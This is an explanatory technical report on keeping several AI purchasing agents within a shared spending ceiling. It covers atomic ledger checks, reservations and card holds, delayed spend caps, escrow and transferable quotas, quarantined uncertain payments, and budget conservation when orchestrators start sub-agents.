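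Sellers might also act alike because they use similar AI agents. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. After accounting for the gap between an asset's price and its value, they found that more capable models made more similar decisions, and that using models from different companies made no significant difference. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found that models from the same developer share more errors. Neither study tested agents that accept offers, but both suggest that 20 sellers' agents may not make 20 independent decisions.

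How many offers the firm can have open depends on how it counts them. The figures below assume that sellers decide independently and that the firm buys nothing else that day:

| Amount counted per offer | Offers allowed at once | Expected cost | Chance of passing $3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500, the worst case | 6 | $300 | None |
| $120, a compromise | 25 | $1,250 | Just under 1% |
| $50, the expected cost | 60 | $3,000 | 39% |

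Counting the worst case guarantees the ceiling but leaves most of it unused, since six offers cost only $300 on average. Counting the expected cost would be a poor choice even for the original 20 offers, because it doesn't guarantee the ceiling. The offers would count as $1,000, leaving $2,000 in the ledger for other purchases. If the instances spent that $2,000, three or more acceptances would take the firm over its ceiling, and the chance of that is 32%.

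The compromise depends on knowing how sellers behave. With one slow day in ten, the risk from 25 offers rises from just under 1% to about 9%. Mohammadi's method has a similar weakness. It charges each transaction at a level that losses should exceed only 5% of the time, but when the charges were set at half the correct amount, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs. Setting them too high only blocked useful purchases, an error someone would notice and could correct.

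The Basel standard uses the worst case. Its limit on large exposures is meant to ensure that a bank survives if a major borrower suddenly fails, and a limit based on the average outcome would not ensure that. A firm that has only $3,000 should also use the worst case. A firm that could comfortably pay $4,000, and set the ceiling mainly to plan its spending, could accept a small risk of exceeding it in return for more offers.

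The firm could also leave all 20 offers open and withdraw the rest after the sixth acceptance. That works if the sellers reply slowly, but several more may accept before the withdrawals reach them. It is safer for the instances to ask for quotes, or to state that no deal is final until the firm confirms it. The firm could then approach hundreds of sellers and count each purchase only when it was ready to confirm it. Some sellers would prefer a binding offer, so the firm might have to pay a little more or lose a few bargains.

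## Reservations, authorization holds and atomic checks

Even if a firm defines exactly what counts toward its ceiling, a race condition between two instances can cause it to exceed that ceiling. Suppose the firm keeps a single shared ledger of its exposure, which every instance checks before buying and updates afterwards. The ledger shows $2,700 of the $3,000 ceiling as spent, and two instances are each about to buy something for $250.

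| Step | Event | Total in the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instance A reads the total and finds $300 left | $2,700 |
| 2 | Instance B reads the total and finds $300 left | $2,700 |
| 3 | A buys for $250 and records the purchase | $2,950 |
| 4 | B buys for $250 and records the purchase | $3,200 |

If A had finished before B read the total, B would have found only $50 left and stopped. Both instances run the same code, which looks correct:

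```
total = read_ledger()
if total + price <= 3000:
    buy(item)
    add_to_ledger(price)
```

*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) calls this failure stale authorization, because the system acts on a permission after the facts behind it have changed. The two purchases may be related only through the total they count toward. In the paper's example, a team has used 9 of its 10 credits, and two agents each transfer one credit out of different accounts. Checking the accounts reveals no conflict, but the transfers bring the team's total use to 11 credits.

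The ledger can also end up wrong if programs calculate a new total and write it over the old one. Suppose instances A and B both read a total of $2,700, add $250 and write back the result. The ledger then shows $2,950 although the firm has spent $3,200, and a third instance can spend another $50 under a $3,000 cap.

### Checking and recording in one step

To prevent the race, the software has to check the total and record the purchase in one atomic operation, meaning that no other instance can read or change the total partway through:

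```
lock the ledger
if total + price > 3000:
    unlock the ledger and stop
total = total + price
unlock the ledger
buy(item)
```

If A gets the lock first, B waits a few milliseconds, then finds a total of $2,950 and stops. The lock can be this brief because each instance releases it before buying the item. Most databases can do the same job with a single instruction that adds $250 only if the result is at most $3,000.

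Programmers often get this wrong even when they know about the problem. *ACIDRain* (Warszawski and Bailis, 2017) gives the example of a function that reads a bank balance, checks it and writes a new one. Two simultaneous requests can each withdraw $99 from an account that holds $100. Even inside a database transaction, which groups several operations together, both requests can still read the old balance under many databases' default settings unless the programmer explicitly locks it.

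"ACIDRain: Concurrency-Related Attacks on Database-Backed Web Applications" reports 22 flaws that attackers can exploit with simultaneous requests. The flaws were in 12 e-commerce applications, which ran on about two million websites. In three of the applications, a customer could spend one gift card any number of times by sending several checkout requests at once. Stricter database settings would not have fixed 17 of the 22 flaws, because the programmers had used transactions incorrectly or not at all. In 2014, an attacker used a similar flaw to empty the Bitcoin exchange Flexcoin, which had to close, by sending thousands of simultaneous transfer requests.

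A business can run for years with such a flaw because a few orders a minute rarely collide. Attackers cause collisions on purpose, but collisions can also happen by accident when five copies of an agent react to the same low-stock notice.

### Reserve, charge, release

The correct version counts the money before the instance has bought anything. The purchase may then fail or cost less than expected, so the ledger needs a way to return unused money. It can reserve the maximum price, then charge the actual price and release the difference.

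| Event | Paid | Reserved | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $2,700 | $0 | $300 |
| A reserves $250, the most it may pay | $2,700 | $250 | $50 |
| B requests $250 and the ledger refuses | $2,700 | $250 | $50 |
| The seller charges A $220 | $2,920 | $0 | $80 |

If the seller had run out of stock, the ledger would have released the whole $250, and B could have tried again.

Reserving too much leaves part of the budget unused. In Khan's test of three agents sharing a locked budget, the reservations let only one agent proceed, although the budget could have covered two. In a larger set of calls to AI models, Khan's default method reserved an average of 6.2 times the actual cost, with a median of 2.5 times. A more exact method reserved almost the right amount but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. The amount to reserve is easier to estimate for goods with a listed price, since the firm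 only has to add tax and delivery.

Reservations also help when a manager has to approve a purchase. Suppose an instance asks for approval of a $900 order while $1,000 is available. If other instances spend $400 before the manager replies, the approval is out of date. The firm could lock the ledger until the manager decides, but no other instance could buy anything in the meantime. Peng and Wu describe two better options. The firm can reserve the money while the manager decides, or check the total again afterwards. Reserving makes sense if managers usually reply within minutes. If they take days, checking again is better, because a few forgotten requests could tie up all the money under the ceiling.

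### Repeated requests and expiry

Networks lose messages, so an instance that gets no reply will usually send its request again. If the ledger received both requests, it would reserve $250 twice. To avoid this, the instance attaches an idempotency key, a unique label that it reuses whenever it repeats the request. When the ledger receives a key it has already processed, it returns the earlier result without reserving more. *Controls*, a documentation page from the payments company Checkout.com, explains that the company's card-issuing service accepts such keys.

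If an instance crashes and its replacement creates a new key, the ledger will treat the repeated request as a new purchase. In *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, the system therefore stores the key and the maximum charge before it sends anything to the seller. If the key is based only on the item and price, the ledger will treat two genuine orders for the same toner as one. The seller also needs to recognise the key, or it may ship a repeated order twice even though the ledger counted it once.

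Idempotency keys don't stop five instances from each ordering the same toner, because each order is a separate request with its own key.

An instance may also crash after reserving money and never release it. Giving each reservation an expiry time prevents the money from staying locked up, but the reservation may expire too early. Suppose a $250 reservation expires after ten minutes, another instance spends the money, and the seller accepts the original order a minute later. The firm has committed the same $250 twice. A safer design puts a deadline on the order and keeps the reservation until some time after that deadline. If nobody knows whether the purchase went through, the ledger should keep counting it.

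### Prices unknown in advance

AI providers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text, and the length of an answer isn't known until the model has finished. *Concordat* (2026), a system for running agents, limits each answer to the number of tokens left in the budget, so the maximum cost in tokens is known in advance. Concordat doesn't have each model's prices, so the application that uses it has to track the cost in dollars.

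Khan points out that limiting the answer's length is not enough for reasoning models, because providers also bill for the hidden tokens these models produce before answering. Early estimates of the hidden tokens' cost have been wrong by a factor of ten. For such models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's limits on reasoning, with reservations as a backup.

A purchasing firm can often limit what it will owe by stating a maximum in its order. If a technician charges $100 an hour for a repair of unknown length, an instance could reserve $300 and authorise three hours of work. The technician would need permission to work a fourth hour, and the instance would have to reserve another $100 before giving it. If a seller won't agree to any maximum, no reservation can guarantee that spending stays within the ceiling.

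### Holds on payment cards

Payment cards have used reservations for decades. When a customer pays by card, the seller asks the issuer, the bank or company that provided the card, to approve an amount. The issuer compares it with the available credit, which is the credit limit minus what the customer owes and any amounts already reserved. If the issuer approves, it reserves the amount by placing an authorization hold. The seller later captures the payment, or reverses the hold if the sale falls through.

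Stripe's *Issuing authorizations* describes this process for cards that businesses issue through Stripe, a payments company. The business pays money into a balance, and Stripe deducts each approved hold from it. With $3,000 in the balance, three of the firm's instances could place holds of $900 each. Only $300 would remain, so Stripe would decline a fourth $900 hold.

Hotels don't know the final bill when a guest arrives. In Stripe's example, a hotel places a hold for $100 and asks for another $20 when the guest orders room service. If the issuer approves, the hold grows to $120; otherwise it stays at $100. A seller can also reduce a hold, which frees the difference immediately.

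Fuel pumps have to set a maximum before the customer starts. The pump sends a request for $1 to check the card, and Stripe holds $100 by default. When the customer has finished, the station reports the actual amount. Some pumps accept partial approval, so the issuer can approve $50 and the pump stops there. A firm's ledger could offer partial approval for purchases that are easy to divide, such as advertising, but not for a single item such as a printer. If an instance asks for $500 of advertising when only $300 is left, it could buy $300 worth.

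Holds typically expire after two days to a week, depending on the card network and payment type. In Japan, some can last 30 days, according to Stripe's *Place a hold on a payment method*. A seller that no longer needs a hold can ask for its release, but the issuer decides whether and when to release it, according to Mollie's *Place a hold for a payment*. An agent that cancels an order may therefore have to wait before it can spend the money elsewhere.

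### When the charge exceeds the hold

A card hold doesn't limit the final charge. Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, a guide to giving AI agents their own cards, includes an example in which an issuer approves $75 but the seller charges $92. The difference might be a restaurant tip or a seller's mistake. If three $900 holds grew by the same proportion, the firm would pay $3,312, although its ledger had counted only $2,700.

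The business can dispute the extra $17, but only after the charge has gone through. Spending limits apply when an issuer approves a hold, not when a seller captures the payment. Stripe says captures of approved holds always succeed, but Airwallex, another payments company, doesn't let sellers capture more than the hold. Sellers usually capture within 24 hours, but hotels, airlines and car rental companies can take up to 31 days.

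A charge can also arrive when there is no hold at all:

- The hold may have expired. Stripe returns the money to the balance, but a seller may still capture the payment later.
- The card network may have approved the purchase because Stripe didn't answer in time. Stripe then holds no money, but the seller can still charge the card.
- The seller's bank may force a charge through without any approval.

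A firm that pays by card should therefore leave some room below its true limit and correct its ledger when the final charges arrive. For purchases with uncertain totals, such as restaurant bills, it should reserve more than the card hold.

The firm can also check its own ledger before each card payment. Stripe can send every payment request to a business's server and wait two seconds for it to approve or decline. If each of the firm's five instances had its own card, the server could check all five cards against one $3,000 total. The firm should make sure a late reply counts as a refusal, because otherwise the limit would not be enforced whenever the server was slow.

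### Hard limits, delayed caps and alerts

Providers may use the word "budget" for a hard limit, a delayed cap or an alert. A hard limit blocks any purchase that would exceed the ceiling. A delayed cap blocks new purchases only after the system detects that spending has passed the ceiling. An alert only sends a message.

Google Cloud offers both spending alerts and caps that take effect after a delay. It introduced the caps as a preview in July 2026, according to its *Cloud Billing release notes*. According to *Manage spend cap budgets*, Google pauses new use of the service when estimated costs pass the cap. Requests already under way run to completion, and the customer pays for them and for anything else it uses before Google's cost data catches up. Google advises customers to set the cap slightly below the most they can afford to spend.

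Each cap covers only one service in one project, so a customer with two services needs two caps and has no shared limit. Lifting a cap to let an urgent job through is also risky, because the cap won't take effect again that month unless someone raises the budget amount.

Spend caps on the Gemini API, which gives developers access to Google's AI models, have a delay of about ten minutes, according to *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026). Google's *Billing* warns that long-running tasks, including agent sessions, may also exceed the cap. Even customers who pay in advance can end up with a negative balance.

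For steady spending, the overshoot is roughly the spending rate multiplied by the delay, plus the cost of requests already under way. Suppose the firm's five instances spend a total of $30 a minute, $6 each, and a delayed cap enforces the $3,000 ceiling. The table uses delays from real services and leaves out requests under way. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* gives a delay of up to 30 seconds for its card limits. The data company Snowflake lets customers update budgets every hour, but its *Cost management — Updating budgets more frequently* (2025) notes that this increases computing costs. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, typically updates budgets every 8 to 12 hours.

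| Delay | Example | Overshoot without individual caps | Overshoot with $1,000 caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | Stripe card limits | $15 | $15 |
| 10 minutes | Gemini API spend caps | $300 | $300 |
| 1 hour | Snowflake's hourly budget updates | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| 12 hours | AWS budgets | $21,600 | $2,000 |

In the last row, the individual caps stop the five instances at $5,000 in total, which is another reason to keep them alongside the ceiling.

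With a ten-minute delay, the firm could set its delayed cap at $2,700 to stay within $3,000. If each instance might also have a $50 order under way, the firm would need to lower the cap by another $250, to $2,450. This works only if the firm knows the highest rate at which its agents can spend. In the running example, the five instances could each place a $900 order within a second, so even a 30-second delay would let the whole $4,500 through.

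Delayed caps are reasonable for cloud computing, where a provider may handle thousands of tiny charges a second and the customer can often tolerate a small overshoot. They are poorly suited to a few large purchases. Khan's tests show that even a short delay can matter when the budget is small. A gateway that checked the budget only after each call to an AI model overspent in all 30 runs, while software that reserved money beforehand never did.

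### The limits of a central ledger

Like the gateway, a ledger misses orders that instances place by email, as well as charges that sellers force onto a card. The firm can find some of these by comparing the ledger with its bank and card statements every day, but by then it already owes the money. If it finds a $400 charge that the ledger missed, it can at least lower the next day's ceiling to $2,600.

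An instance that loses its connection can't check the ledger, so it has to stop buying or use an allowance set aside beforehand, as it would during an outage.

Even an accurate ledger also does not prevent unnecessary purchases. If all five instances order the same $900 of toner, the ledger approves the first three orders and refuses the other two. The firm stays within its ceiling but spends $2,700 on toner when it needed only $900 worth.

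## Dividing a budget among agents that cannot consult one ledger

A shared ledger keeps total spending under the cap only while every agent can reach the ledger. An agent may lose its connection, or spend through a platform that doesn't check the firm's ledger. The firm can still keep the total under the cap if it divides the cap in advance and gives each agent a share that no other agent can use. This share is called an escrow quota, after the banking practice of setting money aside for a particular purpose.

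Suppose the firm divides its $3,000 ceiling into five quotas of $600. In general, a ceiling *B* is split into quotas *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ that add up to *B*, and instance *i* checks only that its own spending *s*ᵢ is at most *b*ᵢ. Then *s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ ≤ *b*₁ + … + *b*ₙ = *B*, so the total stays within the ceiling even if the instances never communicate.

Like the trading firm's sub-limits, quotas can block purchases the firm could afford. If one instance tries to place a $900 order, its quota blocks the order even though the other four instances have $2,400 unused between them. If all five try to place $900 orders, the firm buys nothing, although a shared ledger would have allowed three of the orders.

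Unequal quotas help if the firm can predict which instances will need the money. Three quotas of $900 and two of $150 also add up to $3,000, and they allow three of the orders. But the firm also has to guess how many instances might start. If ten could run, equal quotas fall to $300 each, even on days when only five run.

### Reserving part of a shared number

The method comes from O'Neil's 1986 paper *The Escrow Transactional Method*, which deals with numbers that many programs update at once, such as a warehouse's stock of an item. If each program locks the number until it finishes, the others have to wait, possibly while a person decides what to do. An older method avoided long locks by checking the stock when a program asked for an item and again when it finished, so a program could pass the first check and fail the second.

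O'Neil's method lets a program reserve a quantity. The database grants a reservation only if it could fulfill that one and every outstanding one, regardless of which programs cancel or the order in which they finish. Suppose a warehouse has 100 printers and two customers have reserved 60 and 30. The final stock could be 10, 40, 70 or 100, depending on which orders go through. The database has to refuse a third customer who wants 20, because only 10 printers will remain if both earlier orders go through.

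Reservations in a firm's shared ledger follow the same principle. O'Neil described setting amounts aside within one database, and later researchers gave such amounts to mobile computers to use while disconnected.

### Which rules agents can follow alone

In *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) worked out when separate copies of a database can accept changes without consulting each other. An invariant is a rule that must always hold, such as "total spending is at most $3,000". Suppose two copies start from the same state and change separately, each following the rule. The changes are invariant confluent if merging the copies always gives a state that also follows the rule.

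Bailis and colleagues proved that a system can let each copy answer requests alone and guarantee that the copies later agree on a valid state if and only if this condition holds.

Purchases under a spending ceiling fail the test. Suppose the firm has spent $2,000 and two disconnected copies of its ledger each record a $900 purchase. Each copy shows $2,900, which is within the ceiling, but the merged total of $3,800 exceeds it. Heng demonstrated the same clash with a budget of 10. Refunds pass because merging two reductions can't push the total above the ceiling.

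Giving each instance its own range of order numbers prevents two instances from choosing the same one. Quotas divide a budget in a similar way. They replace one rule about total spending with a separate rule for each instance, which only that instance's purchases can break.

Most business rules may not need such treatment. In a standard database benchmark modelled on a wholesale supplier, Bailis and colleagues found that ten of the twelve rules needed no coordination. Avoiding coordination saves time when computers are far apart. If servers in Virginia and Oregon have to agree on every change to the same item, they can make only about 12 changes a second. That is enough for a firm buying toner, but it could delay agents that make thousands of tiny payments.

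### Quotas that agents can transfer

Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015), in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, designed a bounded counter, which lets copies of a database transfer unused parts of a limit to each other. Applied to the firm, each instance calculates how much it may still spend with this formula:

```
left(i) = start(i) + received(i) - given(i) - spent(i)
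```

Suppose instance 1 wants to place a $900 order and instance 2 gives it $300. After the purchase, the records are:

| Instance | Start | Received | Given | Spent | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $600 | $300 | $0 | $900 | $0 |
| 2 | $600 | $0 | $300 | $0 | $300 |
| 3, 4 and 5 (each) | $600 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $600 |

The instances have $2,100 left between them, which together with the $900 spent makes $3,000.

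No instance needs an up-to-date view of the others. Only the instance itself can record what it has spent or given away, so those figures are always current in its own records. It may not yet have received a record of money another instance has given it, but then it underestimates what it has left, which is safe. The recorded amounts never decrease, so when two instances compare records, they keep the larger figure for each entry, and old or repeated messages do no harm. Each instance must process its own purchases one at a time, or it could spend the same money twice.

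In the design, a copy that runs low asks another for half the difference between their remaining amounts, before it urgently needs the money. A copy never gives away more than half of what it has left per request. The asking copy includes in each request how much it has already received from the other, so a repeated request doesn't trigger a second transfer.

Balegas and colleagues tested the bounded counter in three Amazon data centres, in the eastern and western United States and in Europe. A message between centres and its reply took between 80 and 163 milliseconds. They compared it with an ordinary counter, which each program read before subtracting from it. The ordinary counter exceeded its limit, by more as they added programs, while the bounded counter never exceeded its own. Most of the bounded counter's operations finished quickly because they needed no contact with another data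 centre. A few took much longer because a copy had to fetch more of the limit, mainly when little was left.

Transfers can still fail to produce a purchase. If all five instances want to place a $900 order at once, each could get $300 from the next and give $300 to the one before. All five would be back at $600, and none could buy. The firm would need a rule for this, such as serving the lowest-numbered instance first, which would let three of the orders go ahead.

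The same design works for other kinds of budget. *Just-Right Consistency* (2018) applies it to a health system. Each site can record income freely, but it can make purchases without consulting the other sites only until its local share runs out. *Stingray* (2025) uses a bounded counter for cryptocurrency accounts, so that the network can finalise payments from one account without first reaching consensus on them.

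### Money that nobody has been given

A disconnected instance that has used up its quota can't get more until the connection returns. Genliang Zhu and Chu Wang of Accentrust, which develops technology for governing agents, prove in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that no protocol can avoid this.

Suppose $900 of the ceiling is unspent and belongs to no instance's quota when the connection between instances *p* and *q* breaks. The firm would like whichever instance needs the $900 to be able to spend it without asking. It also wants at most one of them to do so. Consider three possible days:

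- On day *E*ₚ, only *p* has something to buy. It has to approve its own purchase.
- On day *E*_q, only *q* has something to buy, and it has to do the same.
- On day *E*ₚ_q, both have something to buy.

Let *h*ₚ(*E*) be everything *p* has seen on day *E* by the time it decides. No message from *q* can reach *p*, so *h*ₚ(*E*ₚ) = *h*ₚ(*E*ₚ_q). Because *p* can't tell the two days apart, it approves the purchase on both. The same reasoning applies to *q*, so on the third day they spend $1,800 between them.

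Tossing a coin doesn't solve this. If each instance approves half the time, both still approve on a quarter of the days when both have something to buy. The firm also loses half of the harmless purchases on days when only one instance has something to buy.

A quota avoids the contradiction by not allowing both instances to spend freely. Let *x*ₚ be 1 if instance *p* may spend the $900 on its own and 0 if it may not, and define *x*_q the same way for *q*. Safety requires *x*ₚ + *x*_q ≤ 1, but the sum would be 2 if both could spend freely. The firm therefore has to assign the $900 to one of them before the connection breaks, or accept that neither can use it until the connection returns.

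### A lost reply and a third payment

Dividing the budget correctly isn't enough if an instance can get money back too early. Zhu and Wang's main example is the case of the two workers and the lost confirmation described earlier. With payments of $900, the firm has authorised $1,800:

| Step | Event | Available in the ledger | Actually paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The coordinator gives workers A and B $900 each | $1,800 | $0 |
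| 2 | B pays $900 | $900 | $900 |
| 3 | A reserves $900 and sends a payment, but gets no reply | $0 | $900 |
| 4 | The coordinator stops waiting and gives A's $900 to B | $900 | $900 |
| 5 | B pays another $900 | $0 | $1,800 |
| 6 | A's payment goes through | $0 | $2,700 |

The coordinator never allocated more than $1,800, but it wrongly treated silence as evidence that A hadn't paid. At step 4, the seller might never have received A's request, or the payment might still be on its way. The coordinator can't tell these cases apart, and waiting longer can't rule out an even longer delay. Idempotency keys don't help, because A's payment and B's second payment are separate orders.

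### Keeping uncertain payments on the books

Zhu and Wang's protocol prevents the third payment by keeping A's $900 charged until someone proves what happened to it. It sorts every dollar of a budget into one of six categories. Partway through a day, the firm's ledger might show:

| Category | Meaning | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Available (*A*) | An instance can spend it | $900 |
| In transit (*T*) | One instance has given it up, but another hasn't accepted it yet | $300 |
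| Reserved (*R*) | It is set aside for a payment that has definitely not gone out | $250 |
| Quarantined (*Q*) | It is set aside for a payment that may have gone out | $900 |
| Committed (*C*) | A receipt confirms that the firm has paid it | $600 |
| Forfeited (*F*) | An administrator has given up on finding out what happened to it | $50 |
| **Issued (*B*)** | **The whole budget** | **$3,000** |

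The ledger has to satisfy *A* + *T* + *R* + *Q* + *C* + *F* = *B* after every step and after any crash. Confirmed charges plus the maximum cost of uncertain payments can't exceed *C* + *Q* + *F*, which here is $1,550.

An instance first moves money from available to reserved and saves the payment details. It then moves the money to quarantine before sending the payment. If it sent the payment first and then crashed, the ledger would show that nothing had gone out, and the money could wrongly become available again. Under the order used here, a crash after the move to quarantine but before sending may leave money in quarantine for a payment that was never sent.

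Every payment passes through a gateway, which can release money from quarantine by providing signed evidence. A receipt moves the actual charge to committed and returns the rest to available. If the gateway never accepted the payment, it can certify this and block the request permanently, which makes the full amount available again. Blocking new requests alone isn't enough, because a payment the gateway accepted earlier may still go through. An administrator can also move the money to forfeited, where it stays unavailable even if a receipt arrives later.

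If the replies to three $900 payments were lost, this caution would tie up $2,700 of the firm's ceiling, possibly for good. A faulty or malicious agent could cause this repeatedly, so Zhu and Wang recommend limiting how much one agent can reserve.

### What the guarantee depends on

The proofs rest on nine assumptions, several of them about record-keeping. For example, each local ledger must save related changes together and keep them after a crash, and nobody can forge a budget grant. The assumptions about the gateway are harder to meet. Agents must have no other way to pay, and the gateway must recognise repeated requests, reject outdated ones, prevent any charge above the reserved amount and give truthful evidence of each result.

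Ordinary sellers often can't offer all of this. An order an agent places by email never passes through the gateway, and a card payment of $92 on a $75 hold breaks the assumption that a charge won't exceed its hold. If a seller provides receipts but can't prove that a payment didn't happen, the firm can still avoid spending the same money twice, but some of it may stay frozen. If the only evidence is an agent's own report, the firm's books will balance but may not match what it has paid.

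The guarantee also applies to each grant of budget separately. If the firm issues five grants of $1,000, all five ledgers can balance while the firm spends $4,500. Zhu and Wang note that to cap the total across several grants, the issuer must start with one budget for that total and divide it into the grants.

Zhu and Wang used software to check every state that a simplified version of the design, with two units of budget and two actors, could reach. The software found no violations in 16,592 states. When they changed the rules to refund money after a timeout, it quickly found an unsafe refund.

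They also built a small prototype with separate databases for the local ledger and the gateway. Across ten test cases, they killed its processes nine times at awkward moments, such as just before or after it saved a payment. A separate checking program found no violations in those cases, and it caught the error in a version that refunded money after a timeout. Typical requests took about 10 to 12 milliseconds on one computer.

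The results are good evidence that the rules handle the crashes the tests covered. But the prototype didn't transfer budget between ledgers, and the tests involved no real sellers or AI models. The results therefore don't show how often replies would get lost in practice or how much money would end up in quarantine.

### Choosing an arrangement

The table compares the three arrangements when five instances each want to place a $900 order under the $3,000 ceiling:

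| | Central ledger | Fixed quotas of $600 | Transferable quotas, initially $600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What keeps the total safe | Checking and reserving in one step | Quotas that add up to no more than the ceiling | Deducting money from the giver before the recipient can use it |
| Unused budget | $300 | $3,000 | $300 if transfers succeed |
| Delay | One exchange with the ledger per purchase | None | None unless an instance needs a transfer |
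| If an instance loses its connection | It can't buy | It can spend its quota | It can spend what it has left but can't get more |

All three arrangements also need to keep uncertain payments charged.

A firm whose instances are usually connected should use a central ledger, and keep quotas for outages and for platforms that can't consult it.

The firm can create quotas from the spending limits its providers already offer. For example, it could limit its cards to $1,800 a day and its cryptocurrency wallet to $1,200. To give the wallet another $300, the firm should first lower the card limit to $1,500, then confirm that the cards' charges and holds don't already exceed that amount, and then raise the wallet's limit to $1,500. If it raised the wallet's limit first, its agents could spend up to $3,300 before the card limit came down.

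## Orchestrators that give sub-agents fresh budgets

A firm can divide its ceiling correctly among its agents and still lose control of the total if those agents start sub-agents whose budgets aren't deducted from the parent agents' budgets.

Many systems rely on attenuation, the rule that a sub-agent may have no more authority than the agent that created it. If an orchestrator with $1,000 gives each of five sub-agents a $1,000 limit, it follows this rule, but the five can together spend $5,000. If each of them then creates five more sub-agents with the same limit, those 25 can together spend $25,000.

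Attenuation works well for permissions that don't get used up. If an orchestrator may read a folder and lets five sub-agents read it too, they can't read anything the orchestrator couldn't.

Money does get used up, so budgets need a stricter rule, budget conservation, which reduces an agent's own budget by whatever it gives to sub-agents. The orchestrator could then give each of the five sub-agents $200, or give one of them $900 and keep $100.

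Software can check attenuation by comparing a sub-agent with its parent. To check conservation, it also needs a record of how much the parent has spent and how much budget the parent has given to its other sub-agents.

### The rule and its proof

Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*, prove that conservation protects the total in a system of agents that write code. Let *b*(*A*) be the budget of agent *A*, and *s*(*A*) the amount that *A* spends itself. If *A* creates sub-agents *C*₁, …, *C*ₖ, the rule is:

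*s*(*A*) + *b*(*C*₁) + … + *b*(*C*ₖ) ≤ *b*(*A*)

Now let *t*(*A*) be the total spending of *A* and every agent below it. The claim is that *t*(*A*) ≤ *b*(*A*) for every agent, and the proof works upwards from the bottom of the tree. An agent with no sub-agents spends only its own money, so *t*(*A*) = *s*(*A*) ≤ *b*(*A*). For any other agent, suppose the claim already holds for each of its sub-agents. Then:

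*t*(*A*) = *s*(*A*) + *t*(*C*₁) + … + *t*(*C*ₖ) ≤ *s*(*A*) + *b*(*C*₁) + … + *b*(*C*ₖ) ≤ *b*(*A*)

Applied to the orchestrator at the top, this means that the whole tree spends no more than the orchestrator's budget.

The term *s*(*A*) is easy to forget. If an orchestrator gives away its entire $1,000 and then buys something for $100, the tree can spend $1,100. Talluri and colleagues illustrate the rule with an example in which three sub-agents' budgets take up all 100 of the orchestrator's permitted tool calls, so the total stays within 100 only if the orchestrator makes no tool calls itself.

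The software checks a whole plan before any agent starts, so it can reject an over-allocated plan before it costs anything. Retries come out of the same parent budget, so replacing a failed sub-agent doesn't add money. But the proof assumes that every action has a fixed cost. If costs vary, the guarantee covers only the expected total. A purchasing firm can avoid this weakness by counting each purchase at the maximum price reserved for it, as long as sellers can't charge more.

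### Sub-agents with two parents

The proof also assumes that each sub-agent has one parent. Suppose an orchestrator divides $1,000 equally between sub-agents *A* and *B*, and both use the same delivery agent, *C*. Each gives *C* $300, and *C* finishes the job with $300 left. If *C* reports the unspent $300 to both parents, each may take it back:

| Step | *A* has | *B* has | *C* has | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
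| The orchestrator divides $1,000 | $500 | $500 | $0 | $0 |
| *A* and *B* each give *C* $300 | $200 | $200 | $600 | $0 |
| *C* spends $300 | $200 | $200 | $300 | $300 |
| *A* and *B* each take back $300 | $500 | $500 | $0 | $300 |

The last row adds up to $1,300. The same mistake can happen when *C* receives its budget. If *A* and *B* both tell *C* to draw on one shared fund of $300, *C* may add the two amounts and conclude that it has $600.

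To prevent this, the ledger should give every grant its own number and record which grant each purchase or refund belongs to. Under this rule, an agent's spending plus the grants it gives can't exceed the grants it receives. When these amounts are added up over all the agents, each grant between agents appears once as money given and once as money received, so it cancels out. Only the original $1,000 remains, and total spending can't exceed it, however many parents an agent has.

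### Limits that apply to one chain at a time

*AIP* prevents an agent from delegating a larger budget than its own, but it doesn't limit the total across sub-agents. The protocol's tokens carry a budget ceiling, not a running balance. When an agent delegates a task, it adds a signed block to the token, and a block that raises the budget fails verification. But a verifier receives only the chain of blocks that leads to one agent. If an orchestrator with $5 issues ten tokens for $5 each, all ten pass, and the software that runs the agents has to detect that they total $50.

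*AIP* also limits the length of a chain, by default to three delegations, but this doesn't limit how many sub-agents each agent can have. If every agent has five sub-agents, the third level has 125 agents.

In *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), a sub-agent inherits the amount its parent has already used, and its limit can't be higher than its parent's. If an orchestrator has spent $300 of its $1,000, a new sub-agent starts with at most $700. Muruaga proves that a sub-agent's "blast radius", a score for the damage it could do, can never exceed its parent's, and the accounting is the same for money.

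The theorem applies to a parent and one sub-agent, so it doesn't limit the combined spending of several sub-agents. If two sub-agents start when the orchestrator has $700 left, each could have a budget of $700. Software that keeps one count of spending for the whole session would prevent them from spending $1,400 together, but the theorem doesn't require one.

Muruaga suggests reducing the blast-radius limit by 30% at each delegation as a cautious default. The same rule applied to spending limits would still let the total grow if an agent has several sub-agents. With five sub-agents per agent, each level could spend 3.5 times as much as the level above it. A fixed reduction keeps the total from growing only if the share passed to each sub-agent, multiplied by the number of sub-agents, is at most one.

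### Deducting each grant

Other designs deduct a sub-agent's budget from its parent's. In *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026), an orchestrator issues subcontracts with their own budgets, and the software refuses them if those budgets total more than the orchestrator's. The orchestrator typically keeps 10–15% in reserve for unexpected costs. When a sub-agent finishes, its unused budget goes into a pool for the others.

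When one agent hands work to another, *Concordat* deducts the sub-agent's budget from its parent's. It also refuses to create a sub-agent with no limit on a resource, such as tokens or dollars, that is limited for its parent. An early version mistakenly accepted negative amounts. If an orchestrator with $1,000 gave a sub-agent −$500, the subtraction would raise the orchestrator's own budget to $1,500. The two budgets would still add up to $1,000, so a check on their sum would miss the error, but the orchestrator could spend $500 too much. Conservation therefore also requires every budget to be zero or more, and the next version rejected negative amounts.

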